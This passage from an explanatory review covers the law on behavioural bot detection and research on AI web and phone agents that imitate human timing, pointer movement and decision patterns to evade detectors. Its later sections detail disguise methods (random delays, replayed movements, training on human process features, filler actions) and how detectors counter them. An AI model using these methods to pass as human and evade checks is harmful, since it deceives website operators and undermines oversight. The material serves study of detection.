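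This is the researchers' reading of the law, and it depends on what the website does with the data. The same keystroke log could be used to spot a bot or to recognise a returning customer. In the company's own account, given by Elmore and Wolters, Precursor's use of the data is permitted because it evaluates general patterns instead of single actions and doesn't link them to accounts or lasting profiles.

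The need for more samples conflicts with these limits. A detector could gather enough keystrokes by combining several short visits, but only if it could link them to the same visitor. This is fairly simple with a login, but doing it by typing rhythm would mean using the rhythm to single out a person, which Article 9 restricts.

Protecting disabled visitors raises a similar problem. A detector could exempt screen reader users if it could recognise them, but it would then be inferring something about their health. Article 9 also covers health data, and Martínez Llamas and colleagues note that the EU's highest court has extended the article's protection to sensitive facts that a company could infer from other data. W3C reports that many disabled people don't want websites to know about their disability and usually oppose schemes in which only disabled people would register for an exemption.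 A website can avoid the problem by offering everyone another way to pass, such as an emailed code, without asking why they want it.

The GDPR also limits what may follow from a high score. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An extra puzzle on a news site would hardly have such an effect. Martínez Llamas and colleagues give the example of a traveller who loses access to a bank account because the bank's system classifies them as a bot. They conclude that such a person must be able to reach a human who can reverse the decision, even if only afterwards.

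This rule may also apply to a company that only supplies the score. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, a bot score could count as a decision if a bank relied heavily on it to lock customers out.

The United States has no single rule. California's Consumer Privacy Act counts "keystroke patterns or rhythms" as biometric information if they contain identifying information. The definition covers characteristics that a company uses, or intends to use, to establish someone's identity, so a detector that never identifies anyone may fall outside it, much as in the EU. Illinois's stricter Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written permission before collecting biometric identifiers, and it lets people sue. But its list of identifiers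 includes only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry, not typing rhythm or pointer movement.

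## What happens when machines imitate human variability

Few of the agents in the studies described so far tried to look human. Most of the behaviours that gave them away, such as 5-millisecond gaps between keystrokes, were default settings that a developer could change. Wang and colleagues describe bot detection as an arms race and warn that future agents may behave more like people. How much harder this would make detection depends on which properties of human behaviour the agents reproduce.

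### Four levels of imitation

The simplest imitation matches an average. Suppose people wait 2 seconds between actions on average, and a developer makes an agent wait exactly 2 seconds every time. The agent's speed looks human, but the coefficient of variation of its waits is 0.

To match the spread of people's waits too, the agent could draw each wait at random from a distribution with many short values and a few long ones. A histogram of its waits would then look like a person's.

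Matching the order is harder because a person's actions depend on one another. One slow action often follows another, people slow down after a mistake, and a long paragraph delays the next click. Different kinds of action are also linked. For example, people have to select a text field before typing in it, and Elmore and Wolters report that Cloudflare's Precursor checks for this.

The hardest part is matching how behaviour changes with the task, the person and the length of the session. Someone may type their own address quickly and a booking number slowly, read more carefully before paying, and tire after an hour. Another person does the same things at a different pace. An agent would have to imitate the same person believably for the whole session, and an operator with fifty accounts would have to imitate fifty different people.

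Random delays can match the average and spread of human waits but not their order, because each delay is independent of the one before it and of what is on the page. Suppose neighbouring waits in human sessions have a correlation of 0.3, so long waits tend to follow long waits. Independent random waits have a correlation of 0, whatever distribution they come from. Adding random noise to a series that already has the right order weakens the correlation, and noise with the same variance as the original waits halves it to 0.15.

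A detector needs a fairly long session to tell whether waits are correlated. In a series of n independent waits, the measured correlation varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 waits and 0.2 for 25. A correlation of 0.3 therefore stands out clearly from 0 after 100 waits but not after 25. On a short visit, a detector may be able to check only speed and spread.

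### Random delays and a prescribed procedure

*Known By Their Actions* tested two ways to disguise an agent's behavior, random delays and a prescribed browsing procedure. The experiments show how well an agent can hide which model it runs on, but not whether it can pass as human.

Longer random delays made the original classifier less accurate, but retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. This is partly because random delays make the models' timing more similar without making it identical. Suppose one model's waits have a standard deviation of 1 second and another's have a standard deviation of 3. A delay drawn evenly from 0 to 5 seconds has a standard deviation of about 1.4 seconds. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the new standard deviations are about 1.8 and 3.3 seconds. A classifier retrained on delayed sessions can learn the new boundary between the two models.

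The retrained classifier also gave more weight to measurements that delays don't affect, such as the share of actions that were key presses and how often clicks landed on links.

The prescribed procedure changed what the agents did as well as when they did it, but retraining reversed the drop in F1 here too. One classifier trained on both kinds of session had an F1 of 0.889 on the original instructions and 0.910 on the prescribed procedure, nearly as good as classifiers trained on one kind alone. A website therefore wouldn't need to know in advance which instructions an agent had received.

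A detector's accuracy can therefore drop either because the agent has become hard to distinguish from others or because it just looks unfamiliar. Retraining the detector helps to separate the two, because it restores accuracy only if a usable difference remains. Here the models were still about as different as before. Both explanations should also be considered whenever a disguised agent is reported to have "passed" a detector.

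### Replayed human movements

Choudhary and colleagues tested whether disguised agents could pass as people. They trained their detector on humans, simulated bots and undisguised agents, and then tried four increasingly realistic disguises against it.

| What the agent imitated | Sessions | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Curved pointer paths, human-like click lengths and random pauses | 150 | 150 |
| Pointer paths from a neural network trained on human movements | 300 | 300 |
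| The same paths with a slight tremor and human-like timing | 300 | 300 |
| Replayed recordings of real pointer movements | 524 | 524 |

Each replayed movement was recorded from a real person, so its speed, curves and order of corrections were human, though the researchers had to adjust the path to end at the right target. In principle, replaying a recording reproduces the order of human variation as well as its spread, at least within a single movement. The detector caught these agents in all 524 sessions, so its true miss rate on them is probably below about 0.6%.

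Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to traces left by the automation software. According to the paper, the agents' clicks still arrived without the usual preceding pointer events, and their scrolling still lacked wheel events. A more realistic pointer path can't remove either trace.

One reason for caution is that the replayed movements came from the same CAPTCHA recordings as the detector's human examples. The detector therefore labelled a person's movement "human" in its original recording and "agent" when software replayed it. Traces left by the software could explain this, but so could the difference in how the human and agent sessions were recorded.

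Part of the paper's explanation doesn't fit its set-up. The paper lists the agents' nearly constant click lengths among the properties that a disguise can't change. But several disguises used click lengths sampled from people. If those lengths reached the page, something else must have exposed the agents.

The test also did not cover agents that deliver input to the browser differently from Playwright. Later in the year, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reported a stress test at Simon Fraser University. Agents altered in several respects at once passed the checks used in that test, although the timing between actions remained a possible signal.

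### Training a model on human behaviour

Changing the software around a model doesn't change how the model makes decisions. Rmus and colleagues tried to change how models decide by training them to behave like people in three of their 30 tasks: the Iowa Gambling Task, the task with numbered tiles, and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which players have to work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning.

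The researchers trained five open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, in two ways. One method taught a model to predict each choice that people made. Small errors in these predictions can add up over a run, so a model may predict single choices well and still show the wrong overall pattern.

The second method added a penalty for overall behavior that differed from the human pattern. During training, the model played through a complete run of the task, and the researchers used the probabilities it gave each option to compute process features, such as how likely it was to switch decks after a loss. The penalty for each feature was the squared distance from the human average, measured in human standard deviations. Training adjusted the model to reduce both this penalty and its errors on single choices.

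Suppose people switch decks after 60% of their losses on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If a model switches after 90% of its losses, its rate is 1.5 standard deviations too high, so its penalty for this feature is 1.5², or 2.25. If training brings the rate down to 70%, the penalty falls to 0.25.

To test the result, the researchers trained a classifier to separate 97 people from eight models that had not been through this training, then counted how often it labelled a specially trained model's run as human. They also ran two harder tests. In one, they left some process features out of the training and judged the model only on those features. In the other, they trained a model on one task and judged it on another. The table shows the average share of runs that passed as human. It includes Centaur, an earlier model trained on more than 10 million human decisions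 from over 160 experiments.

| Model | Features used in training | Features left out of training | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on process features | 66% | 39% | 20% |
| Trained on single choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | not given |

Off-the-shelf models passed in less than 20% of runs. GPT-5 passed in 7.6%, the five open models passed in 3% to 18% before the extra training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never passed.

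Training on process features worked well when the detector measured the same features, but much of the benefit disappeared when the detector measured different ones. On other tasks, it was hardly better than training on single choices. The models had learned to reproduce particular human statistics in one game rather than a general human way of making decisions.

The 66% may overstate how human the models became. The classifier's training data included no specially trained models, so some may have passed, as with the random delays, because their behavior was unlike that data. The largest model passed most often, in 90.5% of runs, but its process features were the furthest from the human averages of any model trained this way, at 0.40 standard deviations on average. The smallest model's were only 0.06 standard deviations away, but it passed in 74% of runs. A classifier retrained on these models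 might detect many more of them.

The training also covered only part of human variability. Many of the features capture how behavior depends on the previous turn, such as switching after a loss. But the penalty is smallest when every run matches the human average, so it doesn't reward a model for behaving like a cautious person in one run and a reckless one in the next. A hundred accounts running on such a model could each look human and still be too alike. The classifier couldn't detect this because it judged one run at a time.

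### Agents that are only asked to act human

Telling an agent to behave like a person takes far less effort than training a model, but there is less evidence on how well it works. In the closest test, the maze experiment by Link and colleagues, classifiers still found 90% of the agents told to imitate people on every measure.

The agent in that experiment could write its own code, so it had some control over its timing. An agent in a fixed harness may have much less control. For example, when Claude typed its forum reply in Wang and colleagues' study, the software set the typing pace, which was still inhuman.

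Instructions have more influence over choices, as the prescribed browsing procedure showed. The person writing a prompt can tell an agent to read a page before clicking, visit an extra page or make a spelling mistake. The agent may still make too many or too few mistakes, or make them in the wrong places, because the prompt's writer may not know how people behave in that situation and the model may not have learned it. For example, few people could say how much longer they pause before an unpredictable word than before a predictable one.

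### What imitation costs

The most obvious drawback of imitating human variability is lost speed. At the typing speeds that Wang and colleagues recorded, a 500-character forum reply takes a student about 109 seconds and Browser Use about 8. Slowing down hardly matters to someone whose assistant books one flight, but an operator who wants to buy concert tickets before anyone else loses the main advantage of using a machine. Running more agents at once can make up for the lost speed, but each agent needs its own believable account. A detector that forces agents to work at human speed can therefore limit some kinds of abuse even if it never catches a well-disguised agent.

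Another drawback is that disguised agents fail at more of their tasks, as Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Turing Test on Screen*. They studied agents that operate phone apps, using models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and UI-TARS. People's taps lasted between 50 and 100 milliseconds, while the agents' lasted almost no time. People paused only briefly between most actions, but one agent typically paused for 5 to 10 seconds and another for 50 to 80 seconds while the model computed.

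To hide these pauses, the researchers filled them with small, purposeless actions such as slight scrolls. The table shows how often a simple rule based on intervals could tell agents from people, and how many tasks the agents completed. Random guessing would be right half the time. In both conditions, the agents also used recorded human swipes and longer taps.

| Type of app | Interval rule right, no filler | Interval rule right, with filler | Tasks completed, no filler | Tasks completed, with filler |
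|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 88% | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| Shopping | 90% | 57% | 71% | 60% |
| Video streaming | 91% | 56% | 84% | 75% |
| Trip planning | 80% | 50% | 71% | 15% |
| Office and learning | 88% | 56% | 52% | 29% |

The filler actions made the interval rule almost useless, but they also lowered the completion rate in all five types of app. A scroll or tap that is meant to do nothing can still change the screen. The model's next action doesn't take that change into account, so it may be aimed at a button that has moved. The size of the drop for any one type of app is uncertain, because completion rates seem to fluctuate a lot. In the video apps, for example, undisguised agents completed 61% of their tasks and agents with human-like swipes and taps completed 84%, though there is no obvious reason the disguise would help.

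The filler actions didn't help agents evade trained classifiers either. The best classifier used 24 measurements of each swipe, and adding filler raised its accuracy to at least 99.7% in every type of app. The fillers hid one regularity but introduced a new one because they repeated the same fixed movements.

Human-like swipes had a similar weakness. In the social media apps, how far a swipe strayed from a straight line had been enough to separate agents from people with 99.7% accuracy. With recorded human swipes, this fell to 55%, but the accuracy of the classifier that used all 24 measurements fell only from 100% to 97.7%. One plausible reason is that the classifier can detect unusual combinations of normal measurements. For example, if software stretches a recorded swipe to fit a longer distance, its length and duration may each be within the human range but unusual together.

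Imitating people can also make an agent less accurate. People's taps scatter across a button, while agents tend to aim for the centre. An agent that scattered its taps without knowing exactly where the button ended would sometimes miss. Adapting human recordings also takes time, and Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent might miss something brief, such as a pop-up about to close. They claim in their abstract that agents can achieve high imitability "without sacrificing performance", but their results for filler actions don't support this. The best classifier was also right at least 94.5% of the time against every disguise they tried.

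These drawbacks may shrink. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a small, fast model to check whether a filler action is safe. They also expect future models to learn human-like movement directly instead of relying on software that alters their actions afterwards. With faster models, the pauses that need hiding would also be shorter.

### Who adapts last

Many of these results depend on whether the agent's disguise or the detector was updated more recently. An agent with a new disguise has an advantage over a detector that hasn't seen it, but retraining the detector can remove that advantage. Rijo reported that commercial tools had low detection rates in Resemble AI's test, which may show how detectors perform before they are updated, although the test is weak evidence.

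Retraining itself takes little time or data. In *Known By Their Actions*, it took seconds, and less than a third of the training sessions (about 50 per model on most of the task sets) were enough to come close to full accuracy.

Finding the right sessions is harder. The researchers knew which sessions had random delays because they had added the delays themselves. A website's owners don't have such labels, and the disguised agents they most need examples of are the ones they have mistaken for people. They can buy access to a commercial agent and record its sessions, but they can't do this with an agent that someone has built for private use. They may have to wait for other evidence of that agent, such as many accounts buying the same tickets and reselling them.

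The imitator also doesn't know what the detector measures. In the experiment by Rmus and colleagues, changing the detector's features cut the pass rate from 66% to 39%, so keeping the features secret helps somewhat. But an agent's operator learns something about the detector every time a website blocks the agent or lets it through. When many websites share a detector, operators get more chances to learn, though the detector's owner also gets more examples.

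Retraining a detector can work only while agents still behave differently from people. If agents produced exactly the same data as people, no detector could do better than guessing. None of the experiments with a retrained or well-trained classifier came close to that point. As agents become more like people, a detector has to draw its boundary nearer to ordinary human behaviour, which risks flagging more people as agents. The retraining experiments didn't measure this risk because they involved no people.

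### Whether fresh tasks keep detectors ahead

If imitation works mainly on familiar tasks, a website could keep changing the task. Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks automatically and testing each one against the most human-like models available. The 20% pass rate on other tasks gives this idea some support.

But in that test each model had trained on only one task, and an operator could train a model on hundreds. Centaur's results suggest that this might help a model pass. Centaur passed about as often on the features left out of the other models' training (43%) as on the ones included (44%), and it had not trained on process features at all. If broad training also carries over to really new tasks, changing the task would help detection less than the 20% result suggests. The experiment doesn't show whether it does, because Centaur has no result for the cross-task test.

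Every new task also needs a human baseline, which shows how people of different ages and abilities do it on different devices. Without one, a website's operators can't tell which answer patterns are unusual. A task that changes every week would need a new group of about 3,000 people each time to confirm a false alarm rate below 0.1%. A company with millions of visitors might manage this by giving new tasks to everyone for a while without acting on the results, but some of those visitors would be agents, and their answers would end up in the baseline.

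Tasks also interrupt people. A bank may be able to justify a one-minute card game before a large transfer, but a news site probably can't. Most websites have to rely on what visitors already do, though they can vary that too. For example, a shop can create a slightly new task by moving a button or reordering a form, without asking visitors to do anything extra.

Zhu and colleagues expect detectors to rely less on single movements and more on longer patterns, such as curiosity, distraction and indecision. A person shopping for a keyboard may open a review, forget about it and return to the first product ten minutes later. An agent could imitate this too, but it would have to use time and computing power on pages it doesn't need. The experiments don't show how well an agent could keep this up, or whether it could imitate fatigue. Each task in the study by Rmus and colleagues lasted less than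 a minute, which is too short for anyone to tire.

A detector could also compare visitors with their own past behaviour instead of with people in general. Zhu and colleagues expect that agents would respond by learning the habits of the person they work for. An agent running on its owner's computer could have far more examples of those habits than the website, which would have none for a first-time visitor.
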